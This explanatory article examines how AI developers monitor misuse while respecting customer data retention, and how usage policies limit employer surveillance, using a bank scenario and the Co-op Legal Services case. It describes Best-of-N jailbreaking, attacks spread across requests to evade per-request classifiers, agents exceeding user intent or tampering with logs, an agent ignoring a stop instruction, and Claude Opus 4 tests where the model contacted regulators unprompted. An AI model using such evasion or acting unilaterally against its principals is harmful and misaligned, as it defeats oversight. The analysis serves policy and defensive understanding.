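A company that uses a closed model can leave much of the work of spotting misuse to the developer. The developer does this better if it keeps customers' conversations for a while, but many companies had bought access to Claude on terms that ruled this out. In June 2026 Anthropic required customers using Claude Fable 5, its new model for general use, to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, and many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not accept this. By November Anthropic was testing a system in which the customer stores the conversations and the customer's own staff follow up on any flags of possible misuse.

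### The June rule

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 came out. It applies to Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models it considers powerful enough to need extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by November, the newest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nothing changed for Claude Enterprise chats, because Anthropic already stored them. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention, mainly companies that build their own assistants on Claude, programmers who use Claude Code under a zero-retention agreement, and customers who get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It would therefore not have changed how Ruth's own chats were stored. But if her bank had also built a loan assistant on Anthropic's programming interface and promised its clients that no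 supplier kept their files, it could not have moved that assistant to Fable 5 without breaking that promise.

Anthropic had been considering such a change for some time, and by April 2 it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. Under the June rule, its staff could not read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

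The rule also applied on other companies' clouds. Some firms had chosen Amazon Bedrock because their data never left Amazon, but to use Fable 5 they had to turn on a setting that let Amazon share their conversations with Anthropic. Amazon warned in its launch announcement that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" (quoted in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*). Three days later, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Fable 5 later returned, but in the meantime anyone who had turned on sharing had to remember to turn it off.

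Amazon has since taken over the human review that Anthropic still requires as a condition of access, so people who work for Amazon may now read flagged conversations. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days and does not pass them to Anthropic.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since a supplier may hold personal data on suitable terms. Contracts and professional rules were probably the larger obstacle. Anthropic later acknowledged that when a firm adds a company to those holding its data, it has to notify its own customers and rewrite agreements. Only people with the right clearance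 may read some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not have that clearance. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* reports that the day after the launch, even Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work.

### Why checking each request alone misses some attacks

Even under zero retention, classifiers examine each request as it arrives and can block one that is dangerous on its own. They are much weaker against an attack spread over many requests.

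Best-of-N jailbreaking is a method of sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that the same account has just failed 299 times.

In other attacks, no single request looks suspicious. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that the attacker sends requests of a kind 1.5 times as common among attackers as among ordinary users. After n such requests, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

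(1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ.

After one request the odds are 1.5 in 100,000, too low for anyone to act on. After 30 requests they are about 1.9 to 1, a probability of roughly 66%. Real requests are less independent than this calculation assumes, because an honest security tester might send a similar series. But a system can combine weak evidence across requests only if it keeps some information from each one.

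Stolen logins pose a similar problem. A thief with an employee's password may ask for the same sort of help as the employee would. The signs of theft are changes in the hours, volume or subject of requests, which a monitor can recognize only by comparing new requests with old ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions that some of the misuse Anthropic had found involved credentials stolen from business customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so a check on any one session would have covered only a small part of the attack.

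The argument also applies to models that misbehave on their own. OpenAI's example is an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. A monitor that checks only the latest step may miss that instruction.

It is less clear that a developer needs the full text. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. With those results alone, it could probably notice an account that had sent 300 high-scoring requests in an hour. Scores would help less against a patient attacker whose requests all score low. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a test comparing how many attacks a monitor catches using only scores and account activity with how many it catches using full conversations. Customers had good reason to want such a test before they gave up zero retention.

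### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's change of course

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which its post *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as a way to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The post notes that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, an obvious reference to Fable 5. The system covers eligible business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that consumer ChatGPT plans will not change, since zero retention never applied to them.

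OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that with more capable models, risks often appear only over a series of exchanges, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The two companies disagreed about whether the developer had to keep the text and let its own staff read it. OpenAI promised to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September. It does not appear to have published the paper by early December, so most of what outsiders know about the system comes from the preview.

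The day after OpenAI's post, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that a copy of the data would still have to be kept, only in a different place. The objection is correct, and it also applies to OpenAI's system, which needs earlier conversations to compare with new ones. But for a bank worried about suppliers reading its files, the main problem was where the copy was kept.

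Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, together with Claude Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong to. Anthropic had probably started this work before OpenAI's preview 13 days earlier, because consulting that many companies takes longer than that. Still, the preview probably made the June rule harder to defend.

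Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. On Bedrock this lasts until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The concession is hard to reconcile with the June rule, because selected companies have used these models for several months with the same monitoring gap that Anthropic had considered too dangerous. Anthropic could reply that a known company using Claude internally is a smaller risk than a stranger, and it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement. But credentials are stolen from reputable companies too, and Anthropic had cited such thefts in support of retention.

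The public beta opened in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The beta covers Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic had also promised support for Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec's list of where the beta runs doesn't include it.

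### Who stores, who reads and who receives the flag

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank's loan assistant sends Claude a request and receives an answer as before, and the usual classifiers check the request on the way. The request and answer then go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

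Anthropic's software scans a moving window of this stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The bank can retrieve the case from its storage or through a programming interface, and feed it into its existing security software. The case contains no prompts or answers, so an analyst has to look up the conversations to find out what happened.

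Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. So a bank that chose only its own storage might still have Anthropic's reviewers looking at flagged conversations. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment.

OpenAI's system works similarly, with two differences. The customer can leave the conversations on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that OpenAI's staff don't have. And when the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can appeal and may share conversations to support the appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. OpenAI's staff review them even under zero retention,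 because US law requires the company to report such material.

The table compares these systems with zero retention and with the June rule, both as Anthropic applied them on its own platform. For Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it shows the case of a customer that has chosen all three options.

| | Where the conversations are | Who holds the keys | Whose software reads them | Who receives a flag | Who may read the text |
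|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Deleted after the answer, except some flagged text | No stored text to encrypt, apart from flagged text | Anthropic's, one request at a time | Anthropic | Possibly Anthropic's reviewers, if it kept flagged text |
| Retention by the developer | Anthropic's servers, for 30 days | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Anthropic's, across requests | Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic's reviewers |
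| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Anthropic's or the cloud company's, across requests | Customer | Customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's systems or OpenAI's | Customer | OpenAI's, across requests | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

The customer's key gives only partial protection. It lets the bank cut off access later, and a thief who copied the stored files could not read them. But software generally can't search encrypted text for signs of an attack, so the monitor needs readable text while checking it. During that time, the promise that no employee of the developer reads the text depends on how the developer builds and runs the monitor. OpenAI's white paper was the natural place to explain this.

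Anthropic now classes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a form of zero retention, but its exception for flagged conversations applies even under zero retention. Read literally, the exception could allow Anthropic to keep the conversations that a bank most wants to review by itself, which would contradict Anthropic's account of the beta. A bank would be wise to settle this in its contract.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the arrangement, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. Under the arrangement, Anthropic's batch-processing service rejects new requests, and its hosted agents won't run. Other features still work but aren't covered. For instance, if the bank's assistant runs code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep that data for up to 30 days, and no error message warns the bank's programmers.

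### One stolen key under four arrangements

Suppose a thief gets the access key for the bank's loan assistant and uses it over the next four nights to prepare an attack on a hospital. In 60 short sessions, he asks for help reading a network diagram, writing a script that tests passwords, and making a program run without showing a window. A programmer might have a legitimate reason to ask for any of these.

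Under zero retention, the classifiers block two of the requests, but the thief rewords them and continues. Anthropic has two high scores and perhaps the text of those two requests, but it can't connect them with the other 58 sessions, and the hospital gets no warning. Unless the bank's own software keeps a log, the bank may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

If Anthropic keeps the conversations, its software can connect the sessions by Saturday. A reviewer opens them, recognizes a hospital's network, suspends the key and contacts the bank. Because the bank's staff have been using the same key during the day, the reviewer may come across clients' loan files, which is what the banks objected to. The reviewer also has to guess whether the bank employs security testers who work at night.

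With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the software finds the same pattern and the bank receives a Safety Case on Saturday. An analyst on duty phones the team that built the assistant, learns that nobody was working, and cancels the key within the hour. The bank has handled the case faster than Anthropic could have, and no outsider has read a loan file. But if nobody checks the queue until Monday, the thief can keep using the key for the rest of the weekend, unless one of Anthropic's classifiers intervenes.

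In OpenAI's system the bank receives the alert, and OpenAI learns that one of its customers has a severe problem in the cyberattack category. OpenAI could suspend the key on Saturday night without reading any conversations, which would protect the hospital even if none of the bank's analysts were working. But if the sessions had come from the bank's own testers, the suspension would stop the loan assistant, and the bank would have to appeal and perhaps hand over conversations to get it back.

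Another weakness of storage in the customer's cloud is that a thief who broke into the bank's cloud account, and not just its account with the developer, might be able to delete the stored conversations or the cases. AI agents could also do this without a human thief, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with logs. A copy on the developer's servers would be harder to reach.

### How many flags are false

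Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security chief now has to provide staff to review the alerts. The number of alerts depends mainly on how often the software flags innocent people, because real attacks are rare.

Take an insurer with 40,000 employees who use an assistant on 22 working days a month. The software assesses each account every day and wrongly flags 0.05% of those it assesses. That produces

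40,000 × 22 × 0.0005 = 440 false flags a month.

Suppose thieves take over two accounts a month and the software catches 90% of these, or 1.8 on average. Then only about one flag in 245 is real. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the false ones take 220 hours a month, the work of about one and a half full-time analysts. Keeping the analysts alert may be the harder problem, because one who checks 15 flags a day would go more than three weeks, on average, between real ones.

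The insurer could ask for a higher threshold, if the system allows one. If that cut the false flag rate to 0.005% and the software still caught 60% of the attacks, the insurer would get 44 false flags a month, and about one flag in 38 would be real. But the software would miss nearly ten attacks a year instead of two or three. Neither developer appears to have published such rates for its system, so a customer can't calculate this with real figures before signing up.

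To clear these flags, the insurer's security team would often have to read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Someone whose work is unusual, such as a fraud investigator who asks how criminals forge documents, might be flagged repeatedly.

A developer with 500 customers of this size would receive 220,000 false flags a month and need more than 700 reviewers to check them all. It avoids that expense by sending the flags to customers. The customers asked for this division of labour, but the developer also benefits from it.

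### What the developer still learns

Customers have good reasons to review their own flags. A bank, for example, knows which of its staff test security systems and who is on holiday. Its analysts can phone the person concerned and already have clearance to read the files. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design, says that the bank has custody of the data and Anthropic operates the detection.

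However, each customer sees only its own traffic, as it would with a self-hosted model. If the thief used keys from five companies in turn, each company might see too little evidence to flag. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI could at least notice five alerts of the same type in one week, though it couldn't tell from their category and severity whether they belonged to one attack.

How much Anthropic could notice is uncertain. Its classifiers still score every request as it arrives, and it can still enforce its usage policy. But Anthropic says the flags from the new monitoring go directly to the customer, and it doesn't say whether it keeps a count of them. Its software creates the cases, so it could easily keep one without reading any conversation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to be able to police malicious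 use under the new system, which would be difficult if it learned nothing from the flags. Anthropic presumably learns even less on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the safeguards.

The developer also loses a way to find its own mistakes. Anthropic promises not to use the stored conversations to train its models or its classifiers. That reassures customers, but a reviewer's verdict on a false flag helps improve the system, and the verdict now stays with the bank. Classifiers do go wrong. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time. Thirty days of stored conversations would have been far too little to check that whole period, under either the June rule or the new system.

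Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misbehaving models as less likely when customers use them than when they are used inside Anthropic. But it calls such harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does arise from customers' use, whereas it describes most reversible threats inside Anthropic as likely to be mitigated. A system that finds misbehaving agents at customers' sites could help close that gap, provided the customers act on what it finds.

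In its announcement, Anthropic leaves the next step to the customer's staff and mentions no deadline for opening a case or duty to report back. Amazon has a firmer procedure for Bedrock. It may email a customer to ask about a suspected violation, and can suspend access if nobody replies. OpenAI can also act without the customer's cooperation, because it receives the signal itself.

### Reasoning and the employees' view

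It is unclear whether the new monitoring includes the model's reasoning. Anthropic lists thinking among the features its zero-retention arrangements cover, so Anthropic doesn't store it. The material sent to the customer's storage is called "Sealed Safety Data", and Anthropic's retention page doesn't specify whether it includes reasoning. Pogorelec describes the contents simply as inputs and outputs.

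Anthropic hides raw reasoning from customers to prevent copying, so it is unlikely to put 30 days of readable reasoning in a bank's cloud account. Either the stored data omits the reasoning, or it includes the reasoning in a form the bank can't read, like the encrypted blocks customers already receive. In the first case, the software that checks for misbehaving agents across many sessions has to judge them by their words and actions. In the second, the software might be able to read an agent's plans, but the bank's analyst, who has to decide whether the flag is right, could not. OpenAI's preview mentions prompts and responses but not reasoning.

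Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's preview are addressed to companies, and neither mentions telling employees about the monitoring. In some countries, an employer may have to consult its staff before monitoring them. This matters to employees because a company that moves from zero retention to one of these systems gains a stored record of what its staff typed, which it may not have had before.

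The June rule was better for Ruth in one respect. If she had asked the loan assistant how to refuse an order to approve a loan too early, Anthropic would have kept the conversation for 30 days, but its reviewers had no reason to care about her manager. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the conversation goes into storage that her employer controls. The bank decides who has access and whether anyone may search it for purposes other than security. It can make the access log as strict as Anthropic's was, or never look at it. The change is probably better for the bank's clients, since fewer companies hold their files.

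### When the customer is the wrongdoer

A flag works as a warning only if it reaches someone who wants to stop the misuse. For example, the director of a private investigation firm might tell staff to use an AI agent to break into a rival company's email. If the monitoring software detected the agent trying passwords over several days, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it would send a Safety Case to the firm's head of security. A head of security who had helped plan the break-in could close the case, and the rival company would never hear of it.

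Anthropic has some protection against this because it decides which organizations are eligible, and a firm of this sort might not qualify. The ordinary classifiers might also block some of the agent's requests. But eligibility checks work best against companies that exist to commit crimes. They are less useful against a respectable company where one department does something illegal, or where the person who reads the flags is the one misusing the model. For example, a reputable bank could employ a dishonest security analyst, who would be the first to see any flags about his own misuse.

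OpenAI's system does better here, because the investigators cannot stop the signal from reaching OpenAI. But the firm can claim that the rival hired it for a security test, and it can choose which conversations to share to support its appeal. OpenAI would have to decide whether to suspend the firm without knowing if it is honest. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the conversations. Retention by the developer protects outsiders best in this case, which is the strongest argument for the rule that the banks rejected.

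A company may also have reason to keep quiet even when it did nothing wrong on purpose. If the bank's agent breaks into another company's database by mistake, the flag is evidence that could be used against the bank in court. The bank's lawyers may advise it to fix the fault and say nothing. The developer then doesn't learn that its model behaves this way, and can't warn other customers whose agents might do the same.

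One compromise would be to send the developer the category and severity of each serious flag, as OpenAI does, and to require the customer to respond within a few days. If the response was missing or unconvincing, an outside reviewer with the right clearances could read the conversations. The developer's staff would almost never see the bank's files, and a dishonest customer could no longer close the matter alone. This would cost money, and banks might resist even a cleared outsider, though they already let external auditors see confidential files.

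None of this would catch misuse that the software isn't looking for. The signals Anthropic names for the new monitoring are about cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen credentials and agents that go beyond what their users intended. An employer that used the model to work out which of its staff were likely to complain probably wouldn't set off any of them.

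## Co-op Legal Services: what developers' rules forbid an employer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies restrict how an employer may use AI to monitor its staff. A British case offers a way to test those rules. On October 8, 2026, The Guardian reported, based on a whistleblower's account, that Co-op Legal Services was using a system built on an OpenAI model to grade its staff's phone calls with clients. The staff don't use this system as an assistant, but an employer could score the transcripts of a workplace assistant in much the same way.

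### More than 50 checks on every call

Co-op Legal Services is part of the Co-op, a group better known in Britain for groceries and funerals. It advises on wills, estates and probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that an AI system records each client call, assesses more than 50 aspects of it and gives it a percentage score. Managers use the pass and fail results to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the monitoring began a couple of months before The Guardian's report and affects dozens of staff. The firm uses the data partly to find ways to increase sales.

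One employee told The Guardian that this was different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes", because the system covers every word. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, quoted in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), objected that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers".

The firm answers that the system supports staff and doesn't make decisions. It told Rose that nobody had made a formal complaint or raised a grievance, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative reference to the system. This is weak evidence after two months, since employees have to give their names to file a grievance, and the one who spoke to the newspaper did so anonymously. The firm has a better argument about clients, which is that a recently bereaved person may not notice wrong advice about probate, and a supervisor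 who listens to one call in fifty will rarely catch it.

It is not publicly known whether the firm buys from OpenAI directly or from a supplier that builds on OpenAI's model, or whether any of the criteria concern emotions. Both points matter under the developer's rules.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, six weeks after the story broke. The previous version, which ConductAtlas' *Usage policies* summarizes, already prohibited inferring emotions in the workplace and automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive sectors without human review. So the two most relevant rules applied to the Co-op system from the start.

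The rule on emotions allows exceptions only for medical or safety reasons. Whether the Co-op system complies depends on how the firm worded its criteria. A model can answer "Did the adviser offer condolences?" from the words alone, but it would have to infer an emotion to answer "Did the adviser sound as if she cared?" The firm says it wants to keep empathy central to its service, and a criterion for empathy could take either form. Burger King's headset assistant, which Tech Times UK also describes, can detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and a rule about emotions would not prevent that.

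Many call centres probably go further. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of call centres in British telecoms and finance. In it, 81.3% of respondents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates whether speech is positive or negative. A company that used an OpenAI model to estimate its staff's mood in this way would appear to break the policy.

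OpenAI also forbids customers to evaluate or classify people by "their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". A narrow reading of this clause is more plausible than one that would rule out grading anyone on politeness, because the same policy requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment. That requirement would make little sense if OpenAI banned all evaluation of workers. An employer can therefore probably grade an adviser on whether she explained the fees. If Ruth's bank used a model to search her assistant transcripts for signs that she was disloyal or likely to complain, it would be profiling her, which the clause names as an example of what it forbids.

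Another OpenAI rule forbids monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". An adviser's words on a work call are mostly not private, but the client's may be, so the Co-op firm would need its clients' authorization too. Assistant transcripts are more of a problem for an employer, because they can mention an employee's migraines or contain draft complaints. OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as authorization. A bank might cite a paragraph in its staff handbook, though Ruth could hardly have refused to accept it.

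OpenAI can also exempt particular customers from some of its restrictions, so an outsider who believes a company is breaking a rule may not know whether OpenAI has given it permission.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's rules don't apply to the Co-op system, but they show what would change if the firm switched to Claude. Anthropic prohibits using its models to track a person by monitoring their communications without consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. Taken literally, this covers recorded phone calls and archived chats. It does not cover anonymised analysis.

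This seems to conflict with Anthropic's compliance interface, which exports employees' conversations in bulk. The two are probably consistent, because the policy governs what customers do with Claude and the interface only delivers text. A bank may therefore export Ruth's chats, but it needs her consent to have Claude go through them and report on her.

Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition is wider than OpenAI's because it isn't limited to workplaces and schools. The Co-op firm would break Anthropic's rule if it used Claude to estimate a caller's distress without a medical or safety reason. It is unclear whether a client phoning from home counts as being in the workplace under OpenAI's rule.

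Another clause prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". That probably means that notifying them is enough.

Anthropic has more detailed requirements for employment, which cover hiring, pay, shifts and "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior". Before an employer acts on Claude's recommendation in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The employer must also tell the worker that AI helped to produce it. The requirements don't apply to internal analysis that isn't itself the final recommendation, and an employer could argue that a call score is only material for coaching. That argument would be stronger for a summary of a call than for a pass or fail result that managers use to assess performance.

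These protections for employees are recent. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the 2025 version required human review and disclosure only when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, so an employer that scored its own staff would probably have been exempt. The current version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026, applies to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. When The Guardian published its story, Anthropic's rules would therefore probably have protected call handlers less than OpenAI's did.

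The table applies the rules to both uses. The Anthropic entries in the middle column assume that the firm had built its system on Claude.

| Rule | Scoring client calls | Scoring staff from assistant transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no monitoring of private information without authorization | Allowed if clients have authorized it; staff's work talk is mostly not private | Forbidden without authorization if the transcripts include private matters |
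| OpenAI: no evaluation by social behaviour or personal traits | Probably allowed if the criteria concern the job | Probably allowed for quality of work; forbidden for predicting who will complain |
| Both: no inferring of emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Allowed for checking words; forbidden for judging mood | Forbidden for scores of morale or frustration |
| OpenAI: human review of high-stakes employment actions | Allowed if managers really decide | Allowed on the same condition |
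| Anthropic: no tracking of communications without consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Anthropic: qualified review and disclosure when evaluating workers | Allowed with both | Allowed with both |

### What human review can catch

Both developers rely heavily on human review, and the volume of scores makes it difficult. Suppose a firm has 40 advisers who each take 15 calls a day, and the system gives 50 verdicts on each call. That is 30,000 verdicts a day. If 2% of them are wrong, managers receive 600 wrong verdicts daily. For an adviser who has handled a call perfectly, the chance of a perfect score is

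0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

assuming that the errors are independent. Nearly two thirds of flawless calls would get at least one undeserved fail.

No manager can check 30,000 verdicts, but a manager could check the few that would affect someone's pay or lead to a warning. The adviser is better placed to spot an error, because she knows what happened on the call. In their survey, Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. Workers elsewhere reported unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing marks for their tone or accent. According to union representatives, sentiment scores could change variable pay by up to 40%.

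Neither developer's policy gives workers a right to see their scores or challenge them. Anthropic at least requires an employer to tell the worker that AI was involved in a decision about her. OpenAI requires a human reviewer but doesn't require the employer to tell the worker that AI was involved.

### Who has to tell the staff

The business contracts leave most duties towards employees with the employer. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes the customer the controller (the party that decides why and how personal data is used) and Anthropic the processor. OpenAI's contract assigns the roles the same way.

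If Ruth asked Anthropic for a copy of the data it holds about her, Anthropic would forward the request to the bank. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), OpenAI would also tell the bank, and would not answer Ruth without the bank's written permission. This is normal for a processor, but it means that an employee who enquires discreetly alerts her employer. Each developer also promises to warn the customer, but not the employee, if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law.

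The two companies differ more on notice. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require any organization on its Team or Enterprise plan to tell users that it can access and control the data they submit, even where no law requires such notice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from users for administrators' access to their content. That wording seems to require nothing where the law doesn't require consent.

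Anthropic's rule is better for employees, but an employer can easily satisfy it. A sentence in the welcome email would be enough, and it needn't mention that the security team reads chats or that software scores them. The rule also covers only people who use Claude. The Co-op advisers don't use the system that grades them, so under an identical contract with Anthropic, the rule would not require the firm to tell them anything. The separate duty in Anthropic's usage policy would apply, but only once the firm used a score in a decision about an adviser.

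OpenAI's contract may also reach further. The May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* (a newer one has applied since January 2026) forbids customers to use either the service or their own content in a way that violates OpenAI's policies. If that content includes exported chats, a bank that ran ChatGPT transcripts through another company's mood detector would still be in breach. For other material, such as phone calls, the bank could avoid the usage policy by scoring it with gpt-oss, whose users only have to obey the law.

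The choice of email address also matters for employees who want to ask a question privately. According to OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the company may tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work address.

### What the assistant owes the employee

The developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a document called a constitution, which it also uses in training. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the operator (the business that deploys Claude), then the user. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as a new employee treats those of a fairly trusted manager, and follow them without being given a reason if a legitimate one is plausible. By default, it should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. When Ruth uses Claude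 at work, the bank is the operator and she is the user.

An operator can narrow what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should by default:

- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere;
- point them to emergency services if a life is at risk;
- not deceive them into thinking they are talking to a person, or manipulate them against their interests;
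- refuse to take part in illegal action against them, including unauthorized data collection;
- refuse to demean them in ways they would not want.

These protections would stop the bank from instructing Claude to coax Ruth into revealing whether she had joined a union. They do much less for a Co-op adviser, or for Ruth after the conversation ends. If the bank gives her transcript to a second copy of Claude to grade, the user is whoever requested the grade, and Ruth is only someone the text is about. The constitution asks Claude to consider the interests of such people, but it doesn't give them the protections on the list.

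OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In a workplace, the employer and the employee may want different things, and the five values alone don't determine how much weight to give each party's wishes.

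### Whether it should mention that others can read the chat

Suppose Ruth asks, "Can my manager see this?" An assistant usually can't see the bank's retention settings or the list of people with access. It could honestly answer that it doesn't know the bank's arrangements, but that employers can often export conversations from company accounts, so she should not assume this one is private. If the bank had instructed it not to discuss monitoring, it could decline to answer and suggest she ask someone else. Telling her the chat was private would be deception, which goes against both developers' rules.

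It is harder to decide whether the assistant should mention the logs unasked. People would soon ignore a warning that appeared in every conversation, and a permanent notice on the screen would work better. An employer trying to catch a thief might also object to an assistant that reminded everyone about the logs. But when an employee begins to describe an illness or a grievance against a named manager, a one-sentence warning takes little time, and she may not get another chance to reconsider. The warning would hardly reduce the employer's safety, since the logs are not there to catch draft complaints.

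### When the assistant finds wrongdoing

An assistant with access to files may come across evidence that the employer is breaking the law. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which researchers gave the model evidence of serious fraud, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. The model sometimes wrote to regulators and journalists on its own initiative.

In its constitution, Anthropic now asks Claude to rule out reporting severe misconduct to outsiders in practice. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle once other options have run out, but considers Claude's judgment not yet good enough and the harm from mistakes too great. Claude may raise its concerns with the people it is working for and may refuse to continue.

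There are good reasons for this. An agent sees only a few files and can't interview anyone. A loan that appears to lack a check may have had one on paper, and a fraudster who can plant instructions in an invoice could also plant evidence against an innocent manager. Claude also has so many users that even a tiny rate of false accusations would harm a lot of people. But outsiders are harmed when everyone the agent works for is involved in the fraud, because its objections then go only to those involved.

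At Ruth's bank, the rule's effect would depend on who was using Claude. If Ruth asks for help with her complaint about early approvals, Claude can help her write it and explain where she might send it. If her manager, Martin Hale, asks Claude to approve the same loans, it can object and refuse, but it would be raising its objection with the person responsible.

Hale's transcript would then contain the objection, and a reviewer on the security team might read it. Monitoring could thus alert the bank to problems with its own managers. This would happen only if Claude put the objection in its answer, because the bank's transcripts leave out the reasoning, and only if someone reviewed managers' sessions as well as their staff's.

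### Who could complain

Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of breaking the usage policy, slow its access, or suspend or terminate it. OpenAI may also remove access or impose other penalties, and it provides a way to report misuse and to appeal its decisions. An employee, a union or a client could send either company a report. Neither company's policy commits it to answering the person who reports or to keeping their name from the employer.

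The developer could find some breaches without a complaint. A system that grades calls presumably sends similar instructions with each call, and a classifier could detect an instruction to rate the speaker's mood. But the developers' misuse monitoring doesn't appear to cover this. If the Co-op firm bought its system from a supplier, OpenAI's customer would be the supplier, and OpenAI might not know which employer a request was for.

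There appears to be no public case of OpenAI or Anthropic suspending an employer for monitoring its staff. Rose's article mentions no action by OpenAI over the Co-op system. The developers may have dealt with some cases privately, and a warning might be enough to make a company drop a criterion that breaks the rules. They also have a commercial reason for restraint, because their customer is the employer. Each developer could at least show whether it enforces its surveillance rules by publishing how many business customers it has warned or suspended under them, without naming those customers.

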